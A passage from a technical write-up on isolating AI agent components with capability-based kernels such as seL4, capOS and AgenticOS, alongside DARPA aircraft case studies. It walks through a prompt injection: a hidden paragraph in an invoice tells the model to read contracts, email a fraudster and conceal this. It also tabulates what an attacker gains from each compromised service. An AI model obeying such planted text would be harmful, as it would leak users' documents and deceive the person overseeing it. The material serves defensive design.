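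For an agent, the most valuable boundary separates the programs that a model's output can steer from the programs that can act on the world. The planning and inference services belong on the same side, since whoever controls the model's text largely controls the plan. Separating planning from inference does little against prompt injection, but it is still worthwhile because inference software is large and often serves several users, and a bug in it shouldn't expose the task record or give access to the tools.

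### Seven domains for the invoice task

The division below uses three services from earlier in the example: the file service, the mail gateway and the supervisor. At the file service, badge 41 permits reading the invoice folder. At the mail gateway, badge 57 permits sending one email to the accountant. The table leaves out each domain's own memory, thread and processor-time budget.

| Domain | Capabilities it holds | Has no capability to |
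|---|---|---|
| Planning service | Send to the orchestrator (badge 7); read the bookkeeper's request, the model's answers and the tool results; write prompts, and reports for the bookkeeper; signal the inference service and the display | The workers, file service, mail gateway, supervisor or network |
| Inference service | Read the model's weights and the prompt; write the answer; signal the planning service | The orchestrator, any tool, any document or the network |
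| Tool orchestrator | Receive requests; read the task's limits; write jobs for both workers and read their results; write tool results for the planning service; signal all three; send to the audit log | The file service, mail gateway, supervisor, display or network |
| File worker | Send to the file service (badge 41); read its jobs and the invoices; write its results; signal the orchestrator | Any other document, the mail gateway, the model or the network |
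| Mail worker | Send to the mail gateway (badge 57); read its jobs; write its results; signal the orchestrator | The mail password, any document or the network |
| Approval display | Use the screen and keyboard; send to the supervisor; write requests for the planning service; read its reports and the gateway's finished emails; signal both | Any document, the mail password, the model or the network |
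| Audit log | Receive entries; write to a reserved area of the disk | Any other service |

"Read" and "write" here refer to shared memory. Each shared page has a single writer, so the planning service, for example, can't alter a tool result after the orchestrator has written it.

The bookkeeper chooses the folder and the accountant's address in the approval display, and the supervisor sets up badges 41 and 57 from those choices. The planning service does not work out the limits from the wording of the request, although that would be more convenient, because the model would then be setting the limits of its own authority.

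The mail gateway requests the bookkeeper's approval because it has the email exactly as it will be sent. If the orchestrator requested approval instead, the mail worker could change the text after the bookkeeper had approved it.

### The request, message by message

With no attacker involved, the task runs as follows:

1. The bookkeeper selects the folder and the address and types the request. The display calls the supervisor, which registers the two badges and gives the orchestrator the task's limits. The display then writes the request for the planning service and signals it.
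2. The planning service writes a prompt with the request and the descriptions of two tools, "read invoices" and "send email", and signals the inference service.
3. The inference service writes its answer, a proposed call to "read invoices", and signals back.
4. The planning service sends the proposal to the orchestrator. The message arrives with badge 7. The orchestrator replies at once with a job number, so the planning service doesn't have to block while the tool runs.
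5. The orchestrator checks that badge 7 may use this tool and that the arguments have the right form. It makes an entry in the audit log and passes the job to the file worker.
6. The file worker calls the file service 12 times, once for each invoice, extracts the text and signals the orchestrator. The file service makes its own log entries.
7. The orchestrator copies the text, cuts it to a maximum length, marks it as tool output and passes it to the planning service.
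8. The planning service adds the text to the prompt. The model returns a total and proposes an email to the accountant.
9. The orchestrator copies the draft, compares the address with the task's limits and passes the copy to the mail worker.
10. The mail worker formats the email and calls the mail gateway with badge 57. The gateway checks the recipient and shows the finished email on the display.
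11. The bookkeeper approves it. The gateway reduces the count for badge 57 to zero, sends the email and logs the result.
12. The result goes back through the mail worker and the orchestrator to the planning service, which writes a report for the bookkeeper. The supervisor revokes both badges.

This takes fewer than 100 crossings between domains, not counting the disk and network drivers. Even if each crossing took as long as a notification on the Skylake chip, 100 of them would take only about 31 microseconds.

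### The same request with the hostile invoice

Nothing changes until the file worker returns the invoices, one of which contains the grey paragraph. The worker can't distinguish the paragraph from the rest of the invoice, so the text reaches the model. Suppose the model follows all of its instructions.

The model first requests a listing of the bookkeeper's home directory, but the orchestrator has no such tool and returns an error. The model then calls "read invoices" with the path of a contract as the argument. The tool accepts only invoice numbers from 1 to 12, so the orchestrator refuses again. If a bug let the path through, the file service would still refuse it, because badge 41 doesn't cover contracts. The orchestrator also refuses an email to the fraudster's address, and the gateway would block it if the orchestrator didn't. The audit log now has three refused calls in a task that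 should have had none, which is a good reason to alert the bookkeeper.

The fraudster can still influence the email to the accountant, which could contain a wrong total or a sentence asking the accountant to pay the fraudster's invoice into a new bank account. The kernel and the badges don't prevent this, because the address is right and the call is permitted. The bookkeeper sees the email before it goes out and would probably notice a strange sentence, but could easily miss a wrong total.

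The paragraph also included an instruction to the model not to mention any of this, and the planning service writes its report from the model's output. The display should therefore show, separately from that report, the gateway's record of what it sent.

If invoices had a fixed electronic format, the file worker could return only numbers, and the grey paragraph would never reach the model. Real invoices vary too much for this to work every time, but it would suit regular suppliers.

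### What a compromised service gains

An attacker who exploits a bug to run new code in a domain can do more than prompt injection can, including everything the domain's capabilities allow:

| The attacker controls | What the attacker gains | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Planning service | The request and the invoice text; any tool proposal, as often as the budget allows; false reports to the bookkeeper | Other documents and other recipients |
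| Inference service | Every prompt, including other users' prompts if they share the server; full control of the model's answers | Direct contact with the orchestrator or a tool |
| Tool orchestrator | Both workers, without the orchestrator's checks; false tool results | Anything beyond badges 41 and 57; sending without approval |
| File worker | All 12 invoices; control of what the model reads | Any direct way to send them out |
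| Mail worker | The draft email; the chance to change it or to waste the one permitted email | Another recipient; hiding the change from the bookkeeper |
| Approval display | The bookkeeper's power to start tasks and approve emails | Only what the supervisor would refuse the bookkeeper |
| Audit log | The chance to read, forge or erase entries | Any action on files or mail |

An attacker who controls the planning service can do little more than one who can make the model obey any instruction. A compromised orchestrator is less dangerous than its position suggests, because the file service and the gateway enforce the task's limits again. Without that second check, an attacker in the orchestrator could read every document and write to anyone. The damage is greater if one orchestrator serves many tasks, because it then has access to all their workers.

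The approval display is the domain that most needs protection. An attacker who controlled it could start a new task with the contracts folder and the fraudster's address, and the supervisor would allow it, because the bookkeeper might want to send someone a contract. The display is therefore in the trusted computing base for almost every guarantee in the example. It should show only plain text of limited length and reserve part of the screen for approvals, where the planning service's reports can never appear.

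The three supporting services are just as sensitive. The gateway has the mail password, the file service can read all the documents, and the supervisor can create a domain with any authority. The division keeps hostile text mostly away from them. The file worker and the inference service, which handle the most untrusted material, have the authority least useful to an attacker.

### capOS: a model without tools

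The *Proposal* for running language models on capOS, an early-stage operating system in which programs act through capabilities, sets out a detailed plan for a similar division. The model has its own process, which can't start programs or access the user's session, terminal, secrets or approval prompts. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the process may have a connection to a single outside address. No operation in the model's interface accepts a capability as an argument, so a caller can't pass it one by mistake.

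The model returns proposed tool calls as structured records, separate from its ordinary text. A second program, the agent runner, determines how to handle each proposal and never interprets the text as a command. If a user pastes a command that would delete every file and the model repeats it in its text, the runner does not execute it.

For each proposed call, the runner checks that it has offered the model a tool of that name and that the arguments fit the tool's description. It then applies the tool's permission mode:

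| Mode | What the runner does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| auto | Runs the call without asking | Reading files, listing folders |
| consent | Shows the call and its arguments and waits for the user's answer | Writing files, starting programs, sending network requests |
| stepUp | Requests a narrow, temporary capability from a policy service called the broker, which may require the user to log in again | Destroying data |
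| forbidden | Refuses the call; the tool is on the list only so that the model can explain it | Administration, in an ordinary user's session |

The runner puts a time limit on each permitted call, shortens or redacts the result, and returns it to the model. Refusals also go back to the model. Further limits apply to the number of rounds in a turn and to the tokens and time in a session. For each executed call, the runner logs the model's identity, the exact arguments, the tool description at the time, and the permission decision.

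An earlier capOS draft had the model write a whole plan for the user to approve in advance. The developers dropped this partly because a user can't sensibly review a twenty-step plan, and partly because a useful agent chooses its next step after seeing the last result.

None of this needs special support in the kernel, which treats the model and the runner as ordinary processes with different capabilities. The permission modes can therefore be changed without modifying the code that enforces isolation.

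The runner is the weak point because it holds all the session's capabilities, including the user's home folder, the program launcher and the means of asking for approval. The threat model assumes that the runner is trustworthy, but it also assembles prompts from untrusted documents, parses the model's proposed arguments and shortens tool results. In the invoice example's terms, it combines the planning service and the tool orchestrator in one domain and adds the workers' authority. An attacker who found a bug in its parsing code could read the contracts and send them without anyone's approval. The stepUp mode limits this a little, since the runner has to get those capabilities from the broker when it needs them.

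The default modes are a problem even when the runner works correctly. Reading files is automatic, so if the session covers the home folder, the grey paragraph could cause the contracts and any saved passwords to be added to the model's prompt without the bookkeeper being asked. Only the consent prompt for the email would then stop them from leaving the machine, and if the model ran on a vendor's servers, they would already have left. The runner may withhold tools from a conversation, but the bookkeeper would be much safer if the runner held a capability to the invoice folder alone.

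The proposal's other arrangement, for sessions in a web browser, avoids the runner's main weakness by putting the planning code and the session's authority in different programs. Code in the web page can run the conversation and call a model provider directly, but it holds no capOS capabilities. It sends each proposed tool call to a gateway on the capOS side, which checks and executes it. For a destructive call, the gateway requires fresh confirmation tied to the exact tool, arguments and turn, and a click in the browser isn't enough. A designer could get the same separation on one machine by moving the runner's conversation loop into its own process.

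All of this is still a plan. According to capOS's *Current Status* page, the kernel runs in QEMU, a computer emulator. Separate address spaces, capability tables and messages between processes work, and a process can pass on a capability by copying or moving it. Storage, working networking, user identity, policy enforcement, a general way to revoke capabilities and the text shell that would contain the runner are unfinished or future work. The first planned version of the model service will return prepared tool calls, which would let the developers test the runner's four modes before they have a working model.

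### AgenticOS: interfaces made for one task

Tencent's AgenticOS divides the work in a similar way but changes what the agent can ask for. The agent runs in an Agent Capsule above the Ghost Kernel, and its requests to the outside world pass through two more layers. The Logic Shutter checks each request against the task's permissions and keeps the audit log. The Semantic Boundary Gateway carries out approved requests and is the only layer that handles network protocols, passwords and keys.

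Before an agent starts, someone has to supply a manifest, a structured statement of what the task may do. For the invoices, it would list the folder as input, the accountant's address as output, one session with a model, and human confirmation before the email is sent. A build tool called Weaver then creates a set of calls just for this capsule. The agent might get "ReadDeclaredDoc", "ModelInfer" and "SendMessage" instead of general operations for opening files or network connections. If the manifest doesn't list the network, the capsule contains no network functions. Weaver also has to reject code that refers to calls outside the manifest.

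The attack fails because the Ghost Kernel accepts no general system calls from a capsule and the Logic Shutter checks every request. The missing functions wouldn't stop an attacker running code in the capsule, who could write them. Generating the interface is still useful because a reviewer can compare the agent's code with the manifest before anything runs.

Agents can help write new tools, which Zhao and colleagues call Skills, but can't use a new Skill until it has declared its inputs and outputs, passed an automated analysis and tests, and been signed. Otherwise, an agent could easily gain more authority by writing itself a tool. The drawback is that a bookkeeper whose assistant had just written a parser for a new supplier's invoices would have to wait for these checks before the assistant could use it.

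The designs differ most in what an attacker gains by taking over the program that does the planning:

| | Plans the task | Checks tool calls | An attacker in the planning program can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice example | Planning service | Orchestrator, file service and mail gateway | Propose calls |
| capOS, local session | Runner | Runner | Use nearly all of the session's authority |
| capOS, browser session | Code in the web page | Gateway and broker | Propose calls |
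| AgenticOS | Agent Capsule | Logic Shutter | Make requests within the manifest |

AgenticOS does well in this comparison, but Zhao and colleagues call it "a conceptual architecture" and report no implementation, measurements or attack tests. They expect the extra context switches to slow the system down, and ordinary software would need changes to run in a capsule. They also acknowledge that no analysis can fully determine what arbitrary code will do, so Weaver can't guarantee that an agent's real purpose matches its manifest.

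### One mediator or several

The Logic Shutter handles permissions, tokens, data labels and logging for every kind of request, so it is much more complex than the kernel beneath it. Zhao and colleagues suggest splitting it into isolated parts, one each for files, web requests, name lookups and models, plus a policy core.

A single mediator can enforce rules that span several tools because every tool call passes through it. A rule such as "after reading a contract, send no email without approval" depends on both the reading and the email, and one program can easily keep track of both. Reviewers also have only one policy to read and one log to search. But the same program must parse the arguments of every tool, so a bug in its handling of web addresses could give an attacker control over files and mail too.

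Several small mediators limit that damage. A file mediator with a capability only to the file worker can't send mail, whatever bugs it has. But no single mediator has the full history of the task. Although they can share it through a policy core, a compromised file mediator could fail to report that it had read a contract.

A reasonable compromise is to give each tool its own mediator, which parses the arguments and enforces the tool's fixed limits. For rules that involve several tools, the mediator would query the core. It would send the core a short record, such as the tool's number and the sensitivity of the data, but never the documents. The core would hold no capability to any worker. If an attacker took over the core, the rules linking several tools would fail, but the mail mediator would still accept only the accountant's address. The file service can also report what it has released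 directly to the core, so the core needn't rely on the file mediator's report.

One orchestrator is enough for a task with two tools, especially since the file service and the gateway already enforce their own limits. With thirty tools from different suppliers, separate mediators look clearly better.

With either arrangement, the designer has to show that nothing can bypass the checks. *Take a SEAT* (Amundson, Cofer and colleagues, 2020) uses four criteria for a component that guards another: it cannot be bypassed, it can be tested or verified, it runs on every input, and it cannot be overwritten. A design with several mediators needs a separate argument for each one, although each argument is shorter. A military research project has produced such arguments for real components.

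### An aircraft's mission planner on seL4

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme (CASE) to develop tools for building systems that withstand cyberattacks. A team led by Collins Aerospace used the tools on a small unmanned surveillance aircraft. The aircraft's planner, an open-source program from the US Air Force's research laboratory, turns high-level requests from a ground station into flight plans. Although the planner contains no language model, it poses a security problem much like an AI agent's, because it is a large program that its users can't fully trust and its output directs a machine.

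Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, describe the changes. The original software had four main parts: a radio link, the planner, a program that divides flight plans into segments, and a connection to the flight control computer. The team moved the planner, unmodified, into a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and placed small new components around it:

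| Component | What it does | Counterpart in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Three input filters | Pass only well-formed messages from the radio to the planner | None; invoices have no fixed format |
| Output filter | Passes only well-formed flight plans | The orchestrator's check of a call's arguments |
| Geofence monitor | Raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one | The check of the recipient's address |
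| Response monitor | Raises an alert if the planner stops answering | The timer on a tool call |
| Attestation manager and gate | Test whether the ground station runs unmodified software, and block its messages if it doesn't | None |

The filters and the geofence monitor catch different faults. A filter might require a latitude between −90 and 90 degrees, a longitude between −180 and 180, and an altitude between 0 and 15,000, as in an example from Amundson and colleagues. A plan to fly over a forbidden zone can satisfy all these conditions, so the monitor has to compare each point with the map.

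The team's tools generated the code for the filters and monitors from formal specifications, along with proofs that the code meets those specifications. Another tool checked that the seL4 configuration contained every connection in the design and no others. The team's safety argument also includes a check that the planner cannot reach the flight controls without going through the filter.

A separate evaluation team wrote attacks against the original aircraft software. Cofer (2021), in *Briefcase Full of Proofs*, lists them with what happened on the new version:

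- The ground station sent malformed messages, and a filter blocked them.
- Malicious code hidden in the planner replaced a flight plan with one that entered a forbidden zone. The geofence monitor detected this and triggered a return to base.
- The planner crashed. The response monitor alerted the operator.
- Someone added code to the ground station's software to make it send harmful requests. The attestation check detected the modified code.

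Cofer reports that the attacks were ineffective against the hardened aircraft. The second attack is the most relevant to AI agents, because the attacker had code inside the planner and still couldn't make the aircraft follow the bad plan. But the result comes from the company that built the defences, and the slides don't give the number of attempts. The evaluation team also developed its attacks on the unprotected version, so the result doesn't show how well the defences would work against someone who had studied the filters and looked for a harmful plan they would accept.

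The team later applied the method to the avionics of the CH-47F military helicopter, to let crew members connect wireless tablets safely. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes the final demonstration in December 2021, which included false aircraft positions, malicious code on a tablet, and attempts to delete data or display false data. Product engineers with no background in formal methods did most of the work, on time and within budget, although the researchers helped with the specifications. The engineers had underestimated how much processing time the complex monitors would need and had to optimise them. The small aircraft used a fully verified version of seL4, but Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had updated the proofs for the helicopter's hardware.

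The planner in CASE was much easier to check than a language-model agent because its output has a precise format and a bad flight plan is fairly easy to define. A monitor can always tell correctly whether coordinates fall inside a forbidden zone. It can check an email's recipient in a similar way, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for a misleading paragraph. Even in aviation, some harmful commands are valid. Leavens (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, calls attacks that use only commands the protocol allows "stealthy attacks", and adds monitors to seL4's isolation to catch them.

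Collins has since begun to move newer software to seL4. Its RapidEdge system lets several unmanned aircraft plan and carry out a mission together with little human involvement. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes RapidEdge running unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completing a surveillance mission in simulation. The simulation included a development board with the same type of processor chip as the flight hardware, but the team had not yet moved the software to that hardware. The aircraft had flown the same mission at a US Army event the year before, according to the abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2025).

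RapidEdge needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for this was still under development, so the team ran part of the software on seL4 and the rest in the simulated environment. The team had planned but not yet added the firewall, network guard and behaviour monitor. Until it adds them, an attacker who takes over RapidEdge can't escape from the virtual machine, but can still send the autopilot harmful commands through the connection RapidEdge needs for its work.

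## What the kernel must enforce, and what has been proved

The virtual machine around RapidEdge and the seven domains of the invoice assistant both depend on the kernel refusing every request it should. For most operating systems, the evidence for this comes from testing and experience. seL4 also has mathematical proofs, although they cover less than people sometimes assume.

### Six obligations

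A kernel that isolates services has at least six obligations. Suppose the fraudster controls the file worker and the kernel fails to meet one of them:

| The kernel must ensure that | If it doesn't, the fraudster can |
|---|---|
| No domain can forge a capability | Make a capability to the mail gateway, with any badge |
| Every access goes through a check | Find the one system call without a check and use it to map the page that holds the mail password |
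| Authority spreads only through permitted transfers | Receive a capability from another compromised domain over a channel meant only for data |
| Memory and registers hold nothing from their previous user | Read a contract that an earlier worker left in memory, or part of a password left in a register |
| No domain can use up the kernel's memory or the processor's time | Stop the supervisor from creating workers, or stop the bookkeeper from cancelling the task |
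| Revocation removes every copy | Keep a copy of the capability with badge 41 and read next month's invoices |

Some of these obligations depend on each other. seL4 keeps its capability tables in the same physical memory as everything else. If one block of memory were both a capability table and a page that the file worker could write to, the fraudster could forge any capability by writing the right bits. Elkaduwe and colleagues describe two rules that prevent this. When a program turns a block of unused memory into objects, the new objects can't overlap, and the block can't already contain objects.

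Because of the second rule, safe reuse of memory depends on complete revocation. If a capability to an old page survived after the kernel reused the page's memory for part of the supervisor's table, that capability would give access to the table.

A kernel that allocates memory from a common pool can run out if one program makes enough requests. On seL4, programs supply the memory for new objects themselves. Trustworthy Systems' *Technical Information* explains that a subsystem's capabilities therefore determine how much physical memory it can consume, including kernel memory.

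Budgets limit how long a domain can run, but the kernel's own work takes time too. If a system call took one second, it could delay other domains by that long, whatever their budgets. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports verified upper limits on how long seL4's operations take on the ARM11, an older 32-bit processor. In 2026 the group was redoing this analysis for a 64-bit RISC-V version.

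### A model of how authority spreads

A long series of permitted transfers might still give the file worker a capability that lets it send mail, so checking each transfer isn't enough to show that this will never happen. Elkaduwe and colleagues studied this problem in 2007 with a mathematical model of seL4, based on the take-grant model that Lipton and Snyder published in 1977.

The model treats threads, pages of memory, endpoints and blocks of unused memory as entities. A capability is a pair (*e*, *R*), where *e* is the entity it refers to and *R* is a set of rights chosen from Read, Write, Grant and Create. Only two of the model's operations can give an entity a new capability:

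- **Grant:** Suppose *a* has a capability (*b*, *R*₁) that includes Grant, and another capability (*c*, *R*₂). Then *a* can give *b* the capability (*c*, *R*₂ ∩ *M*), where *a* chooses the set *M*. The intersection ensures that *b* gets no rights that *a* lacked.
- **Create:** Suppose *a* has a Create capability to unused memory and a Grant capability to *b*. Then *a* can create a new entity, which starts with no capabilities, and *b* gets full rights to it.

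Reading and writing move data but leave the capabilities as they are. Removing and revoking only delete capabilities.

Two entities are linked if either has a Grant capability to the other. A subsystem consists of an entity and all the entities connected to it by a chain of links. The direction of a link doesn't matter, because a Grant capability can often be reversed. If *a* has Grant capabilities to both *b* and itself, it can give *b* the Grant capability to *a*, and *b* can then grant to *a*.

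The isolation theorem concerns a subsystem *S* and any entity *e* that exists at the start:

> If every capability to *e* in *S* has at most the rights *R*, this remains true after any sequence of operations by any entities.

In particular, if *R* is empty, nothing in *S* will ever get a capability to *e*. This also holds for new members that existing members of *S* create.

The proof is by induction on the number of operations. Suppose *a* links *b* and *c* by giving *b* a Grant capability to *c*. To do this, *a* must already have Grant capabilities to both, so *b* and *c* were already in the same subsystem. Creating an entity adds it only to its creator's subsystem, and the other operations add no links. No single operation can therefore join two existing subsystems, and neither can any sequence of them. If a member receives a capability to an existing entity, it must come from another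 member, so the subsystem as a whole gains no new rights over that entity.

Elkaduwe and colleagues checked the argument with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They had first proved a more traditional theorem, that two unconnected entities can never pass capabilities to each other, but found it unsatisfying because it covered only entities that already existed. The isolation theorem also covers entities created later. It can still raise false alarms in small systems where no entity can grant to itself, because links there may work in only one direction.

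### Can the file worker ever get the right to send mail?

The relevant part of the invoice assistant looks like this as a graph. Each arrow runs from the holder of a capability to the entity it refers to:

```
                               Supervisor
                       Grant ┌──────┴──────┐ Grant
                             ▼             ▼
File service ◄─ Write ─ File worker   Mail worker ─ Write ─► Mail gateway
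                       Write │             │ Read
                             ▼             ▼
                          Results        Jobs
                             ▲             ▲
                        Read └──────┬──────┘ Write
                              Orchestrator
```

"Results" and "Jobs" are shared pages of memory, and sending a message counts as Write. The graph assumes that no message or reply between these services can carry a capability.

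Authority can spread only along Grant arrows. Without the supervisor there are none, so the file worker and the mail worker belong to different subsystems. The file worker's subsystem has no capability to the mail gateway, and by the isolation theorem it never will, even if the fraudster also controls the orchestrator and the mail worker.

The supervisor's Grant arrows put both workers in one subsystem, which already includes the right to send mail. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the file worker can't get this right, and the supervisor could in fact copy the mail capability into the file worker's table with one system call. No other domain in the graph could do this, because none has a Grant capability to another. Preventing the file worker from sending mail therefore depends on the supervisor, which makes it part of the trusted computing base.

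Elkaduwe and colleagues show how to avoid this in a fixed system. Their setup program uses 14 operations to create two isolated subsystems that can send each other data. In the last four, the program deletes its own capabilities to what it has created, and then it exits. Until then, everything belongs to one subsystem.

The invoice supervisor can't exit, because it has to revoke the badges at the end of the task. But after starting the workers, it could delete its capabilities to their tables and threads, since it needs only the original badged capabilities in its own table to revoke badges 41 and 57. It could also destroy the workers by revoking their memory, though it would have to build new ones for the next task.

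Adding Grant capabilities carelessly could undo this. Suppose a developer lets the orchestrator grant capabilities to both workers, perhaps to give them documents more quickly, and the orchestrator can also grant to itself. A fraudster who controlled all three domains could then do the following:

1. The orchestrator gives the mail worker a Grant capability to the orchestrator.
2. The mail worker uses it to give the orchestrator a capability to the mail gateway.
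3. The orchestrator passes that capability to the file worker.

No step breaks a rule of the model. This is why a reviewer should look at whole subsystems and not just at direct connections.

The theorem restricts capabilities but not data, so the file worker's text can still reach the accountant through the orchestrator and the mail worker, as the task requires. Elkaduwe and colleagues exclude this indirect influence from this analysis.

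### What the seL4 proofs establish

In 2007, Elkaduwe and colleagues had only sketched how to connect their model to the kernel's code. seL4's developers have since proved four main properties of the kernel itself.

**Functional correctness** means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes the effect of each system call in formal logic. If it requires the kernel to reject a message when the sender lacks the right to send, no choice of arguments or earlier system calls can make the verified code deliver that message. Proving functional correctness also rules out common programming errors, such as buffer overflows, in the code the proof covers. The developers finished this proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Heiser says it was 200,000 lines long, and the whole set of proofs has since grown to well over a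 million.

A kernel could still correctly implement a specification that has a security hole. The next two proofs address this by showing that the specification itself enforces security.

**Integrity** means that a domain can't change data without permission to write it. The file worker, for example, can't alter the planning service's record of the task. A related proof covers availability, meaning that one domain can't stop another from using resources it's authorised to use. Heiser notes that neither proof covers delays.

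**Confidentiality** means that a domain can't learn data without permission to read it. The proof also rules out leaks through information stored inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that confidentiality holds only between security domains, which are groups of threads that a special scheduler keeps apart. As described, the invoice assistant doesn't use this scheduler, so the proof doesn't apply between its seven protection domains.

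**Binary correctness** means that the machine code does what the C code specifies. Without this guarantee, a compiler bug could introduce a fault into a correct kernel, or a malicious compiler could insert a back door. An automatic tool translates the C code and the machine code into the same form, then uses several logic solvers to check piece by piece that they match.

The years in this table refer to the first proof of each property, on 32-bit Arm:

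| Property | Year | Main assumptions | Processors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 2009 | The hardware, compiler, assembly code and boot code work correctly | 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, 64-bit RISC-V, 64-bit Intel |
| Integrity | 2011 | The same, and isolated domains have no write access to each other | 32-bit and 64-bit Arm |
| Confidentiality | 2013 | The same as for integrity, with separate security domains and no leaks outside the hardware model | 32-bit Arm, and 64-bit Arm since 2026 |
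| Binary correctness | 2013 | The model of the processor and the checking tools are correct | 32-bit Arm (ARMv7), 64-bit RISC-V |

Each proof applies only to particular kernel configurations. For 64-bit Intel processors, an older edition of the seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* lists a proof of functional correctness for the configuration without virtualisation, but no security proofs.

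Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, finished the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit Arm in 2026 by proving confidentiality. In an abstract for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Proofcraft's Ryan Barry explains that this needed new techniques because the 64-bit Arm version supports virtual processors and floating-point arithmetic. Their data can remain in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs, so the proof has to show that one program can't use it to learn about another.

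The 64-bit Arm result doesn't cover everything the invoice assistant needs. The binary proof covers only ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, so a developer on 64-bit Arm still has to trust the compiler.

The Microkit, passive servers and processor-time budgets also depend on the kernel's MCS configuration. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for MCS on 64-bit RISC-V in 2026, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the proof for 64-bit Arm as ongoing. An assistant built with the current Microkit on a 64-bit Arm board would therefore run on a kernel that the new security proofs don't cover.

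### Faults outside the proofs

Even a kernel with all four proofs can fail if one of their assumptions is false. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the main ones:

- The processor and memory work as documented. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a capability table, no proof would apply.
- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct. They mainly handle entering and leaving the kernel.
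- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a valid initial state.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations.
- The developers have identified all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. Isabelle checks their proofs of these conditions but can't tell whether the list is complete.

The proofs also don't cover leaks through timing, and they assume that devices with direct access to memory don't misbehave. They depend on Isabelle being correct too, but Heiser considers this the least worrying assumption because a small core of the program checks every proof.

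Multicore support is a more practical concern, because an assistant that runs a model locally would probably use several processor cores. The proofs hold only if a single core runs kernel code, and the usual multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. Researchers are looking for multicore designs that would be easier to verify, such as a Riverside Research prototype that runs the kernel on one core and forwards system calls to it from the others.

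Recent release notes show what can go wrong in the unproved parts. The first two rows below come from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), and the other three from the notes for version 16.0.0:

| Fault | Configuration | Does it affect verified configurations? |
|---|---|---|
| A program could crash the kernel with an interrupt for a virtual processor | Multicore Arm with virtualisation | No |
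| Incorrect records of virtual processors could crash the kernel | Intel with virtualisation | No |
| A virtual machine and its monitor could together run their own code in kernel mode | 64-bit Intel with virtualisation | No |
| A cache operation on an unmapped page could crash the kernel | 32-bit Arm without virtualisation | Yes |
| A badly timed switch could let one virtual machine's kernel overwrite a register value in another | Arm with virtualisation | Yes |

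The third fault is the most worrying for AI agents, because many of their tools would run on Linux in a virtual machine. The virtual machine couldn't exploit the fault without help from its monitor, but an attacker who controls the virtual machine may be able to take over the monitor too, and could then have used the fault to take over the kernel and everything it protects.

The last two faults occurred in verified configurations, but in operations that the proofs assume to be correct. The Microkit doesn't give most components the capabilities needed to cause the cache crash, but a supervisor that creates domains on demand could have caused it, because it needs capabilities to unused memory.

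The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, although developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the developers' own record, but outsiders have also done some checking, and in 2026 Anthropic reported some of the problems fixed in version 17.0.0. The Foundation says that release's fixes were in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs. One would expect this pattern if the proofs work, but it doesn't show how thoroughly anyone searched the verified code.

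### Checking the initial capabilities

None of these proofs cover whether the file worker should have a particular capability. If the supervisor gives it badge 57 by mistake, a correct kernel will let the worker use the mail gateway. The initial distribution of capabilities therefore has to match a correct design.

In a fixed system, the Microkit's initialiser distributes the capabilities according to the designer's system description. Heiser describes how the Microkit can establish that the two match:

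1. A compiler translates the system description into CapDL, a formal language that specifies the kernel objects and who has which capabilities to them.
2. Another tool generates the initialiser from the CapDL description.
3. A proof shows that when the initialiser finishes, the capabilities match the CapDL description.
4. From then on, the kernel's own proofs apply to a system whose starting state is known.

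Automation is necessary because even a system with four ordinary domains and one virtual machine can have hundreds or thousands of kernel objects.

The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists verified system initialisation for the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board. But in January 2025, Heiser wrote that the proofs about the Microkit and CapDL were incomplete and based on an older version of the Microkit. Developers using the current version therefore still have to trust some of the translation from their system description to capabilities.

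A correctly implemented description can still be wrong. A channel between the file worker and the mail gateway would pass every step above, because the tools can't detect that the designer didn't intend it. A tool could catch such mistakes by checking the CapDL description for unexpected subsystems. Elkaduwe and colleagues say the necessary connections are easy to compute. They prevented the most dangerous mistakes in their own system by using a description language that can't express a Grant capability between subsystems.

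In the invoice example, the CapDL description doesn't show what badge 41 permits, so an error in the file service's records could expose the contracts even if every kernel capability were correct. The description also covers only the initial state. If a supervisor starts new workers later, someone has to verify the supervisor's code or have another program check each new set of capabilities.

### Attackers inside a helicopter

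Proofs can't replace tests by people trying to break a system, since attackers may find a false assumption that the developers overlooked. DARPA arranged such tests in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which preceded the CASE project described in the previous section. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers used seL4 to separate parts of its onboard software.

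*Quanta Magazine* described the exercise in 2016. A red team, a group of professional hackers working for the programme, had taken over the original helicopter fairly easily. In 2015, the team attacked a hardened version, starting with access to one part of the onboard computer system. It had six weeks but failed to reach the flight controls.

This is good evidence that the isolation worked in a real machine, because the team began with more access than most attackers could expect. But one team's failure in six weeks can't show that no attack exists, and the result applies only to that helicopter's hardware and configuration.

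The exercise also reveals little about AI services. The red team's goal was to break out of a component that had no legitimate role in flying the helicopter. In the invoice assistant, an attacker who controls the model doesn't need to break out, because the model's job is to propose actions that other services carry out. A comparable test would give the red team control of the planning and inference services, then measure how often it could get a harmful email past the orchestrator, the gateway and the bookkeeper.

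## Accelerators, direct memory access and timing

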